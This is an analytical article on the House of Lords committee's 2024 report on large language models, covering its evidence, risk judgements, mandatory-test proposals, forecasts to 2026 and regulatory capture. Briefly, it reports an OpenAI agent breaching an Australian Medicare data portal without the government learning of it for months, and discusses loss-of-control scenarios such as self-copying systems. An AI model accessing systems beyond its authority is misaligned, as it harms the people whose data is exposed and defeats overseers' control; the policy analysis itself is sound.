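# The House of Lords report on large language models and generative AI (February 2024)

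## The committee, its inquiry and what the report concluded

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, a group of thirteen members of the upper house of the UK Parliament. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative peer, chaired the inquiry, which opened in July 2023, and the committee published the report on 2 February 2024. It covers large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these AI systems on very large amounts of text to predict sequences, which enables them to write, summarise, translate and code. The committee examined how LLMs would develop over the next three years and what the government should do in that time. Its best-known conclusion is that ministers had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should pay more attention to economic opportunity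 and nearer harms.

That conclusion was reported more widely than the rest. Research Live, a trade news site, ran a typical headline, *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024), and Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, also picked out the criticism of a "disproportionate emphasis on AI safety". The committee objected to the balance of the government's attention, not to safety regulation itself, though readers of these accurate reports could easily miss the distinction. It supported the government's overall approach to AI and advised against extensive legislation aimed solely at LLMs, but it still wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models because it thought it naïve to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. Parliament's own short version, *AI large language models have started a global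 discussion about the future* (2024), includes the tests. Stowell was still defending them nine months later, but she emphasised keeping them narrow. In the Lords debate, transcribed in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), she asked the minister to confirm that they would apply only to the largest and riskiest models.

### What a Lords committee can do

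Select committees are groups of members who take evidence on a subject and make recommendations. In the Commons, each departmental committee follows one government department. Lords committees study specialist subjects instead, and they have more time for this than MPs do, as Parliament explains in its guide *Select Committees*. This committee covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries. It can question witnesses in public, write to ministers and publish the answers, but it cannot change law or policy.

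The government has undertaken to reply to Lords committee reports within two months when possible. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for replying to this one, according to Parliament's record of the publication. Stowell had herself explained the two-month rule as Lord Privy Seal, when a peer asked about the quality and timeliness of replies, and had offered to take up individual cases (Hansard, 2015). In March 2026, the Leader of the House told peers in a written answer that 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024 had not received a response on time (House of Lords, 2026).

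The members were mostly generalists. One of them, Baroness Featherstone, later called the inquiry "a masterclass" for those outside the AI and technology industries. Several had ties to the arts and media. Baroness Wheatcroft chaired the appointments and oversight committee of the *Financial Times*. Lord Kamall was an unpaid member of the advisory board of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young companies. Both organisations submitted evidence. The members declared these interests in the report, and such interests are ordinary in the Lords, but they are relevant to the passages on copyright and light regulation.

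### Why language models, and why three years

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The government set out its AI policy in a White Paper in March 2023. It decided against a new AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route for people to contest decisions. The principles had no statutory force. A central team in government was to coordinate the work. Government policy was still changing while the committee took evidence. In the middle of the hearings, the government held the AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023 and announced the AI Safety Institute (which became the AI Security Institute in 2025), a state body for testing advanced models, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade.

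Stowell explained the narrow subject at the first hearing, on 12 September 2023. She called AI as a whole "a massive topic" and said she wanted a specific, targeted inquiry (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). LLMs had entered public consciousness with ChatGPT, she said, and if the committee got the report right, it might serve as a case study for how government should handle other kinds of AI. She also wanted to look at "the here and now", which is why the inquiry looked only three years ahead.

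Focusing on the next three years was a sensible way for the committee to produce advice that a minister could act on, but it sidelined slower or more speculative dangers before anyone had assessed them. A disaster that is unlikely by early 2027 could still be a serious worry for 2035. The committee looked further ahead when it considered threats to human survival, but most of its recommendations are based on the three-year window.

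The report called the timing of legislation a "Goldilocks problem". Legislating too early may produce something like the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of each motorcar waving a red flag. But waiting too long may repeat the history of the seatbelt, which dates from 1885 but did not become compulsory for British drivers until 1983.

Developers first pre-train a model by adjusting its parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They may then fine-tune it for narrower tasks. Because training rewards plausible sequences rather than verified facts, the model sometimes produces convincing falsehoods, or "hallucinations". With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters private and controls access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. With an open access model, anyone can download the parameters and change them. BLOOM, from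 the research collaboration BigScience, was an early example. There are several degrees of openness in between. The committee avoided the term "open source" because people disagree about what it covers. Open access spreads power more widely, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.

### The evidence

The committee questioned 41 people in person across thirteen panels and received more than 900 pages of written submissions. Its call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The committee ran no tests of its own, so it based its conclusions about what models could do on witnesses, government papers and published research.

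Oral evidence shows what informed people believe and how they defend it under questioning, but it is a much weaker source of measurements. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce (the forerunner of the Institute), told the first hearing that the computing power available to a model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. The Communications and Digital Committee instead printed 55 million, a figure from a DSIT discussion paper. The members evidently did not just repeat what witnesses told them, but they still relied on other people's figures.

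Many witnesses also had a commercial interest in the subject. Nine of the 41 worked for companies that build or distribute AI models, among them Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and IBM. Another nine came from government or regulators. The rest included academics, lawyers, investors, publishers and people from smaller technology firms. Ideas from witnesses with a commercial interest sometimes reappear in the recommendations. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, known for its open models, asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee recommended that market competition become "an explicit policy objective", but left out open innovation and added that this did not mean backing open models at the expense of closed ones. The recommendation's wording seems to come from Stability AI, but its substance doesn't depend on the company's evidence,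 because the Competition and Markets Authority, which has no such interest, had separately concluded that a good market would need both open and closed models.

The witness list has some odd gaps. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave only written evidence, so the members could not question either in public. Anthropic is not listed at all, although the committee named it among the laboratories behind the most advanced closed models. Copyright holders were well represented. The committee's footnote cites seventeen organisations, from the Society of Authors to Getty Images, for the complaint that developers had trained on their work without permission or payment. The people most worried about extreme risks were less well represented. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, gave oral evidence, but the Center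 for AI Safety, which organised a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, appears only in the footnotes.

The letters are a different kind of evidence, and better on some points. The documents in UK Parliament's *Large language models* show that Stowell wrote to ten regulators on 14 September 2023. The committee used the replies to find out how ready they were to carry out the White Paper. The Equality and Human Rights Commission reported no specialists in AI governance and no data scientists. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency had one and a half governance specialists, and the Financial Conduct Authority had more than 75 data scientists. These figures deserve some trust because each regulator knows whom it employs. Comparing them is harder because each regulator used its own staff categories, and one short of money has reason to emphasise its lack of staff.

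In correspondence with the committee, ministers and officials provided information on budgets and staffing, and the official account of what the government was doing. When the committee asked whether the government was expanding its defences against the criminal and hostile use of LLMs, the government declined to give details, which is very little evidence about the defences themselves.

The visits carry the least weight as evidence. On 5 December 2023 members went to the London offices of Intuit, a business software company, to talk with small firms that use AI. A week later they saw demonstrations at Google and met researchers and entrepreneurs at University College London (UCL). Such visits can show members how people use a product, or raise a problem they hadn't thought of. At UCL they heard that changes in public funding had cut the number of AI doctoral places, and the committee then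 recommended a review of that funding. The director of UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence had made the same complaint in writing. He may well have been right, but UCL stood to benefit.

The committee relied on Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of computer science, for technical advice. He was also a research director at the Alan Turing Institute, which gave evidence to the inquiry. He sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, a software firm whose submission warned against strict regulation. The committee published these interests, and he agreed with the Turing Institute to stay out of its policy work on the inquiry's core topics until the inquiry ended.

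### What the committee recommended

The full list runs to 61 numbered conclusions and recommendations. The executive summary boils them down to ten headlines, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Headline | What the committee asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Prepare quickly | Get ready for a long period of international competition and technological turbulence |
| Opportunity | Rebalance strategy | Widen the government's focus beyond a narrow view of AI safety |
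| Opportunity | Boost opportunities | Invest in computing power, skills and university spin-outs; study the case for a sovereign LLM |
| Risk | Address immediate risks | Speed up work on cybercrime, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation; improve safeguards on bias and data protection |
| Risk | Review catastrophic risks | Develop warning indicators; make safety tests mandatory for high-risk, high-impact models |
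| Competition | Guard against regulatory capture | Make market competition an explicit aim; tighten governance and transparency in DSIT and the AI Safety Institute |
| Competition | Treat open and closed arguments with care | Review the security implications quickly, without rules that stifle competition |
| Regulators | Empower regulators | Staff the central support teams; give some regulators stronger powers; review legal liability |
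| Regulators | Regulate proportionately | Learn from the US, EU and China without copying them; start with accredited standards and audits |
| Copyright | Support copyright | Settle the disputes, by legislation if necessary; let rightsholders check training data |

Regulatory capture, in the seventh row's neighbour above, means that rules come to serve the firms they govern.

 It can happen through lobbying, or because officials who lack technical knowledge come to depend on a few companies for it.

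The Communications and Digital Committee argued for rebalancing on both economic and safety grounds. It said that a country without a strong commercial and academic AI sector would struggle to attract and keep the specialists that safety work depends on. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told members that people often acquire the skills for safety work by working on commercial models. The argument is plausible, but it comes mostly from witnesses who would gain from more support for industry and research.

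The committee asked only for a study of the options for a sovereign LLM, meaning one under the government's own control. It thought an off-the-shelf commercial model too risky for the public sector and doubted that the government could build its own from scratch. It leaned towards commissioning a developer to build a model that would run on secure government systems. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, put the cost of building and maintaining LLM infrastructure at $300–600 million.

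The report supported the White Paper but sharply criticised its delivery. The whole scheme depended on central teams that were to help regulators, yet in November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, regulators giving evidence did not seem to know what was happening with the teams. DSIT said the teams had 23 staff.

Witnesses disagreed about whether to legislate. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, wanted an early start and said developers should not get a "free pass". The Glenlead Centre argued that without its own law Britain would become a "rule-taker", since businesses would follow stricter rules made elsewhere. The Oxford Internet Institute saw some uses for primary legislation but first wanted more clarity about standards and gaps in existing regulation. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries, a consultancy, said that hasty rules could discourage useful work, while late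 ones would have to undo established business models.

The committee concluded that extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs was "not currently appropriate" because the technology was too new, the uncertainties too high and the risk of stifling innovation too great. It took no position on broader AI legislation, which was outside the inquiry. It did want the main regulators to have standardised powers to gather information and conduct audits, and it wanted the government to be able to suspend the release of a dangerous model or order its recall. It had found no clear existing powers to suspend or recall a model, so at least some of its proposals would probably have needed an Act of Parliament. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that he had no "philosophical objection" to legislation and expected "binding requirements" at some point, but that the government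 preferred to stay flexible for now.

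## What witnesses said about risk, and how the forecasts have fared

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's call to rebalance depends heavily on its chapter about risk, where it asked how much harm LLMs might do and how soon. It found that others used words such as "catastrophic" inconsistently, so it borrowed the impact scale in the National Risk Register, the UK government's public list of major risks.

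| Level | Economic cost (pounds) | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee said it used the scale only approximately. A disaster could count as catastrophic on any one of the three measures, so a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost more than £10 billion would qualify. The committee left existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, off the scale.

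The table measures harm in deaths, casualties and money, which leaves out some of what worried the members. Their "reasonable worst case" for disinformation was interference by states or others that damaged confidence in a national election and led to long-term disagreement about whether the result was valid. That would be very serious, but it doesn't clearly fit any row of the table.

### Existing crimes made cheaper

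The committee expected the main risk from LLMs over the next three years to be that they would help people who already meant harm. It rated the likely impacts in cybercrime, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation as minor to moderate, which on the scale it used means up to 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds in losses.

The firmest testimony was about cybercrime. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, spoke to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 19 September 2023. He said the company saw "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the attacks on clients that it responded to, though its wider research had found anecdotes about fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices. He thought AI had raised the risk by a small to moderate amount, when ransomware had already raised it a great deal. Even modest help to attackers can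 be expensive. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which is "limited" on the scale, hit 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million.

Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation company Logically, said that the Internet Research Agency had spent $10–20 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election, and that experts believed someone could now repeat such a campaign for about $1,000. His own breakdown of the costs doesn't support so large a fall. He said that 60–80% of the money had gone on creating and testing messages, which an LLM can automate. Even if automation removed all of that cost from a $10 million campaign, $2–4 million would remain. The committee wrote, more carefully, that private individuals could generate comparable *materials* for $1,000, which is easier to believe because it leaves out the cost of spreading them. Neither claim is an estimate of how many people the material would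 persuade.

The committee worried that terrorists would use the models to produce propaganda and instructions for attacks. As a baseline, it cited 93 deaths from terrorism in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021. Offenders were already using image generators to make realistic abuse material, and they could run the software offline, where nobody would detect it. The committee feared that the volume of this material might eventually overwhelm the police.

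It also discussed bias and data protection as near-term problems but did not rate them on the scale. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, told members that complex social issues were difficult, "and frankly impossible", to quantify. Leaving these harms unrated is reasonable, but it makes them hard for ministers to compare with the others when deciding what to do first.

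### Catastrophe within three years

The committee concluded that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", though it would not rule them out. It described three scenarios:

- **Biological or chemical release.** A model helps someone make and release a dangerous agent. Researchers had found that LLMs could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities.
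- **Destructive cyber tools.** Systems that can improve and copy themselves carry out advanced attacks with little human help. Research suggested that such systems did not yet exist, although developers were making progress on the components.
- **Infrastructure failure.** A model connected to the power grid, the water supply or a military planning system suddenly fails. Engineers might struggle to fix it because they cannot see how the model reaches its outputs.

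The evidence for "not likely" is weaker than it appears. The committee attributed the judgement to "the majority of our evidence" and cited five written submissions, three from developers (Microsoft, Google and OpenAI) and two from the Royal Academy of Engineering and DSIT. It also cited an exchange with two computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Phil Blunsom, but that exchange was mostly about human extinction, and neither estimated the chance of a disaster that killed 1,000 people by 2027.

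The committee also changed the threshold, writing in its formal conclusion of "thousands of UK fatalities and tens of billions in financial damages". This is much worse than the scale's minimum for a catastrophe, and it seems to require both deaths and financial losses. Read literally, the conclusion doesn't cover a catastrophe that only just meets that minimum.

On 28 November 2023, a member of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Professor Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, whether the UK had warning indicators for AI like those for pandemics. "We cannot have those yet", she said, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the path from present systems to catastrophe. By contrast, she could explain in detail how a single case of swine flu might lead to a pandemic. She expected the AI Safety Institute to work out what might go wrong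 with AI and how to measure it.

A low probability can still be reasonable without such indicators. In the biological scenario, the attacker needs materials and facilities, which is a reason for doubt that does not depend on forecasts about models. The cyber scenario has no comparable physical obstacle, so its low probability depends much more on guesses about the next generation of models. The committee said it could not rule out sudden leaps in capability.

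The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes how intelligence analysts give a probability and, separately, their confidence in it. Confidence depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the subject is changing. The committee's judgement would probably have earned a low rating on those criteria. The members recognised the gap, which they called an "intelligence blind spot", and asked the Institute to publish an assessment of the pathways and warning signs as an immediate priority. But they attached no level of confidence to "not likely", and most people who quote the phrase will take it as firmer than it is.

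### Existential risk and the word "exaggerated"

The committee was more definite about threats to human survival, which it thought were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within ten.

Blunsom was chief scientist at Cohere, which builds and sells LLMs, and a professor at Oxford. He did not think LLMs posed a strong existential risk, or one that called for a national response like those to climate change and nuclear proliferation. Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about the LLMs of the time. He called them "a piece of the puzzle" and said they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, an ability a machine would seem to need in order to overcome human resistance.

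Russell used AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and can plan 60 to 80 moves ahead, to explain why planning is difficult in the real world. A robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond would get through that many steps in less than a tenth of a second. People manage because they first decide something general, such as to attend a hearing at the House of Lords, and work out the footsteps later. Russell said that nobody really knew how to make a machine do this in the real world, but that many groups were trying and making rapid progress.

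The committee quoted his remark that he could not be certain the work would take more than 20 years, but left out what he had said just before, that some "distinguished colleagues" thought there might be "as little as five years" to work out what to do. Five years from that hearing is September 2028, well within the committee's decade. The committee also left out his suggestion that AI systems talking with hundreds of millions of people might gradually push countries towards war without anyone noticing, which Lord Griffiths told him had "frightened the life out of me".

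Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those that an existential threat would require. That was a fair description of 2023, but like Blunsom's evidence, it supports the three-year judgement much better than the ten-year one, which depends on how fast researchers develop the missing capabilities. On that question, the committee had an uncertain view from Russell and some conflicting surveys. In some of them, industry respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

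The committee's wording suggests more precision than this evidence allows. "Remote chance", "realistic possibility", "highly likely" and "almost certain" all come from the Probability Yardstick, which UK intelligence analysts use to attach numbers to words. The committee never said it was using the yardstick, but it may well have been, because Defence Intelligence (2023) said the UK intelligence assessment community already used it. Officials also use it to score malicious threats in the National Risk Register, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

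On the yardstick, "highly likely" means about 80–90%, so if existential harm is highly likely *not* to happen within ten years, there is a 10–20% chance that it will. That range is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick, but in the same sentence the committee called existential risk a "remote chance", which means about 5% or less. A risk cannot be smaller over all time than it is over ten years. The sentence is consistent if "remote chance" refers only to the first three years, since "almost certain" leaves a chance of about 5% at most. Otherwise the members were using the words loosely, without particular numbers in mind. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who use other probability language should explain what it means. Those standards are for government analysts rather than peers, but an explanation would have helped here.

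A 10% chance of a global threat to human life would be one of the gravest problems any government has, and even a 1% chance would be hard to dismiss. The committee compared the worst outcomes with a nuclear war that might kill 2 to 5 billion people. A 1% chance of 2 billion deaths gives an expected toll of 20 million, which is 20,000 times the threshold for a catastrophe. Such averages are unreliable when the probability is a guess, but they show why a risk can deserve attention even if it is unlikely.

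The committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" in its executive summary, but did not use the word in the risk chapter or the numbered conclusions. In paragraph 154 it gave the risk a "non-zero likelihood" and acknowledged that some experts were concerned. In paragraph 155 it hoped these concerns would decline, and added that the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities.

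The summary criticises "wider concerns" in general, but the chapter doesn't show that they are exaggerated, because the committee didn't compare particular claims with the evidence. Perhaps the members had in mind people who thought extinction was close, and the testimony does count against that view. The committee relied partly on the complaint that existential risk was a distraction, citing Andreessen Horowitz, a firm called Kairoi and a lawyer at Clifford Chance. But whether a risk distracts ministers is a separate question from how likely it is. Some critics also thought that talk of catastrophe served large AI firms.

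### The mandatory tests

The case for mandatory tests holds even if disaster is unlikely. The committee worried that a dangerous capability might appear suddenly and that the government would be unable to respond. In June 2023 the prime minister announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early access to their models for safety research. But OpenAI's leadership crisis later that year showed that the people who make such promises can be replaced with little warning, and the UK had no testing agreements with Chinese firms.

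The committee proposed compulsory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would have to share the results with the government, and with regulators where appropriate. The government would be able to suspend releases and make developers comply with safety recommendations. It would order recalls and tell websites to take a model down when there was a credible threat to public safety.

The hard part is deciding which models to test and what counts as a pass. The committee considered choosing models by size, computing power, cost or capability, but found none of these a perfect guide. It wanted the Institute to develop a combination of measures that could change with the technology. McLean had told members that AI had no tests equivalent to even the first stage of a drug trial, so Parliament could have created the powers well before anyone knew how to run a good test. Take-down orders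 also can't remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Russell wanted a stricter standard for AI developers, similar to the one for operators of nuclear plants, who have to show regulators that a serious failure is extremely improbable. He proposed "red lines" such as a system copying itself, breaking into another computer or advising terrorists on biological weapons. A system would fail testing if it crossed one, and would be recalled immediately if it did so after release. The committee took up recall but not the red lines. Its more flexible approach may be sensible when the measurements are so poor, but it leaves more room to argue after an incident about whether the threat was credible enough to act on.

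### The forecasts and events up to December 2026

The three-year window ends in February 2027. The committee was broadly right that models would become more capable, though in some areas it was too cautious. In early 2024 it wrote that LLMs struggled with multi-step tasks, and it thought some improvement highly likely. As of December 2026, models working as agents, which take actions on a computer as well as answering questions, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is still far from the planning that Russell described, but it weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that LLMs posed no existential threat, which was that they lacked long-term planning.

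The committee also wrote that "some automation of model development may occur". In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. "Some automation" is accurate, but few readers in 2024 would have expected so steep a rise.

In cybersecurity, the committee thought that tools for mass-producing destructive weapons were limited, but warned that the next generation of models might change this. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding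 flaws was unclear. Comparing the model with a trend is a start on the indicators that McLean said were missing, though it doesn't establish at what point a catastrophe becomes likely.

The committee expected open models to spread and improve without overtaking the best closed models, and that forecast has held up well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models in early December 2026, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), and the best of them are still some months behind the closed leaders. That gap may not give defenders much time. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, but the model still scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

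In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). On the committee's scale, the incident is "minor" at most. It also differs from the harms the committee expected first, which involved criminals and hostile states using LLMs as tools. The committee listed loss of control among the ways harm might arise, but not among its immediate security risks. Breaking into another computer system was also one of Russell's red lines.

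A much larger loss is harder to classify. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). A loss of that size in the UK would rank as "significant", one level above the committee's near-term range. The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps had needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026). It would be wrong to count the whole sum as harm from AI, and nobody has a good way to decide what share to count.

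Neither incident comes close to the catastrophic level. If the window closes without a catastrophe, the committee's "not likely" will have fared well, but that will be weak evidence about whether the risk was tiny or merely low. A three-year risk of 2% would give a 98% chance of no catastrophe, and a risk of 15% would still give an 85% chance. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower figure by a ratio of only about 1.15 to 1.

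## What documents and letters showed about the shift to safety and regulatory capture

The committee's call to rebalance policy makes sense only if policy had shifted towards safety. Its main evidence for that shift is a timeline of government announcements from March to November 2023, which readers can check against the public record.

### From building capability to testing for danger

On 29 March 2023 the government announced a taskforce to build British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. In April it gave the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million to speed up this work, secure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage the adoption of safe models, so safety was one of several aims. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair.

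The government then closed two advisory bodies with wider remits. In July it disbanded the AI Council, which had advised since 2019 on the growth of AI and its use in business and society. In September it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose job was to find ways to get the most benefit from data and AI. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited two sources for the September closure: a transparency notice that the government had since withdrawn, and a blog post confirming that the board had closed.

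Also in September, ministers renamed Hogarth's group the Frontier AI Taskforce, "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating risk", according to a ministerial statement in UK Parliament records. By early November, seven months after ministers had created it largely to build capability, it was becoming the AI Safety Institute. Donelan, the science secretary, told Stowell in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The taskforce's other work, on public services and national capability, stayed with policy teams in DSIT.

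The budgets support the committee's argument less well. The Institute was to get about £400 million by the end of the decade, but during 2023 the government also committed £1.5 billion to computing infrastructure for researchers and businesses, as Donelan (2024) noted in the official response to the report. It announced £500 million of this in November, three weeks after the summit. The committee showed that ministers had changed the purpose of their best-known AI body and the people they consulted, but not that safety had crowded out other spending.

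Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. The committee found some support for this in programmes on fairness, research and business adoption. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, acknowledged that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk. He said the government had disbanded the advisory bodies to become more agile and was still interested in responsible innovation.

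Hogarth defended putting security first. At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's first hearing, Baroness Harding asked him whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than create opportunities. "Not at all," he said. "It is a sequencing challenge." People at the leading companies were warning about cyber and biological attacks, and he thought ignoring them could have serious consequences. This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on work on opportunities following. Seven weeks later, ministers announced that someone other than the taskforce would do most of that work.

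Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute went further, saying big technology firms had largely shaped the summit's narrow view of risk.

### How capture could happen

The committee identified officials' dependence on a few companies for expertise as a route to regulatory capture, alongside the more familiar one of lobbying. This dependence can lead to capture without any pressure from the companies. For example, a department might want a safety standard for advanced models when the only people who know how to test them work for three or four companies. Officials ask those companies, which describe the tests they already run. The resulting standard fits their way of working, and a smaller rival has to hire a compliance team to meet it, even though everyone may have acted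 in good faith. The committee also worried about groupthink, which can have a similar effect if officials and advisers share an outlook that nobody challenges.

There is good evidence that the UK was vulnerable to capture because it lacked expertise. Hogarth said when he arrived at DSIT he found one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had left his PhD to advise the secretary of state. The companies were "marking their own homework" on safety. People he wanted to recruit could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector.

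The letters from ten regulators, which the committee condensed into a table of staff, describe a similar shortage elsewhere:

| Regulator | AI governance specialists | Data scientists and related staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | 0, though more than 20 staff do related work | 60 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 | No figure; "a much larger number" work on AI-related issues |
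| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 0 | 12, plus 20 technologists |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ofqual (examinations) | 0 | No figure; "a range of data experts" |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 | 82 |
| Financial Conduct Authority | No figure; 3 staff in an AI lab | More than 75 |
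| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 |

Six of the ten regulators reported no dedicated AI governance specialists. The three that gave a figure above zero had 12 between them, nine of whom worked for the Information Commissioner. The larger numbers in the right-hand column can be misleading because most of the Bank of England's data scientists worked on monetary policy or in the Prudential Regulation Authority, not on AI oversight. Several regulators also said they lacked the expertise to carry out technical audits, or the powers to get information from developers. The central teams had 23 staff to support some 90 regulators, and ten of those staff evaluated risk.

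A shortage of experts makes capture easier, but it isn't capture. A regulator with no specialists may simply do nothing.

The shortage also complicates the committee's complaint about safety. Hogarth had recruited ten researchers by September 2023, and the Institute had 30 technical experts by the following April. The members thought safety work was taking too much of the government's attention, but it was also the government's most serious attempt to stop relying on what the companies told it. Many of the people with the right experience came from those same companies, which raised the problem of conflicts of interest.

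### The evidence on lobbying

The evidence that companies were actually distorting policy is much weaker. The committee said it had met "mounting concern" about regulatory capture, citing one witness, three written submissions and a Bloomberg story about a quarrel between Google DeepMind and Meta. One submission came from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and warned against a "government-protected cartel". Another came from OpenUK, which promotes open technology. The committee also cited press reports that technology companies were funding the salaries of congressional staff in Washington, and noted that both camps had set up industry forums.

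The witness was Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had sat on the AI Council and had once worked on Amazon's supply chain. He warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", but the committee left out the rest of his sentence, in which he said there were also "serious and important points around security" and about bad actors getting hold of the models. He thought the security problem was real and that companies could exploit it.

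None of this shows that a company had shaped a British rule in its favour. There were hardly any rules to shape, since the White Paper's principles had no legal force. The Open Data Institute's complaint about the summit comes closer to evidence of capture, because companies can influence an agenda long before there is a law, but it was an opinion about the result and did not trace how companies had produced it. The committee called the *risk* of capture "real and growing", and its evidence on expertise supports that. The committee would have needed other evidence to say that capture had occurred.

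Much of the argument was about competition between open and closed models. Closed developers gain from rules that make open release difficult, because they face less competition from models that cost users little or nothing, while open developers gain from exemptions. Microsoft and Google told the committee that they generally supported open technology but that powerful open LLMs needed more guardrails. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that weak competition policy had already left the digital economy with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He said GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop, whereas his team had adapted Meta's open Llama 2 within days.

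All of these companies were arguing for their own interests, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to reject them. Brooks's example shows how open models let a small team compete, and the worry about security is reasonable because a developer cannot recall an open model after release. Camrose accepted both points. He said the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could stay at their current level of ability, but he worried about what malicious users could do with the next generation.

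### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested in AI companies before he took an unpaid government job overseeing work on them. At the hearing on 12 September, he said that he and Sarah Munby, the most senior civil servant at DSIT, had gone through every investment and agreed on measures such as selling shares. He said he would prefer to publish details after this was finished, but would welcome scrutiny.

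Stowell wrote to Munby ten days later. Munby (2023) replied in October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, which she would not publish because it was commercially sensitive. She also said they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, although DSIT had announced four months earlier that measures would take effect from the start of Hogarth's role. Hogarth may have been staying out of the relevant decisions while the sales went through, but the public had no way of knowing.

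After a private discussion with Munby, the committee said it was reassured by how seriously the government took the matter. It wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. It criticised the government for publishing too little about the measures and for setting no deadline to confirm that they were complete.

DSIT has since published a much fuller register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Its February 2025 version lists four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three at their June 2023 value, so that he gained nothing from events after his appointment, and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. The register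 does not include the dates of the sales.

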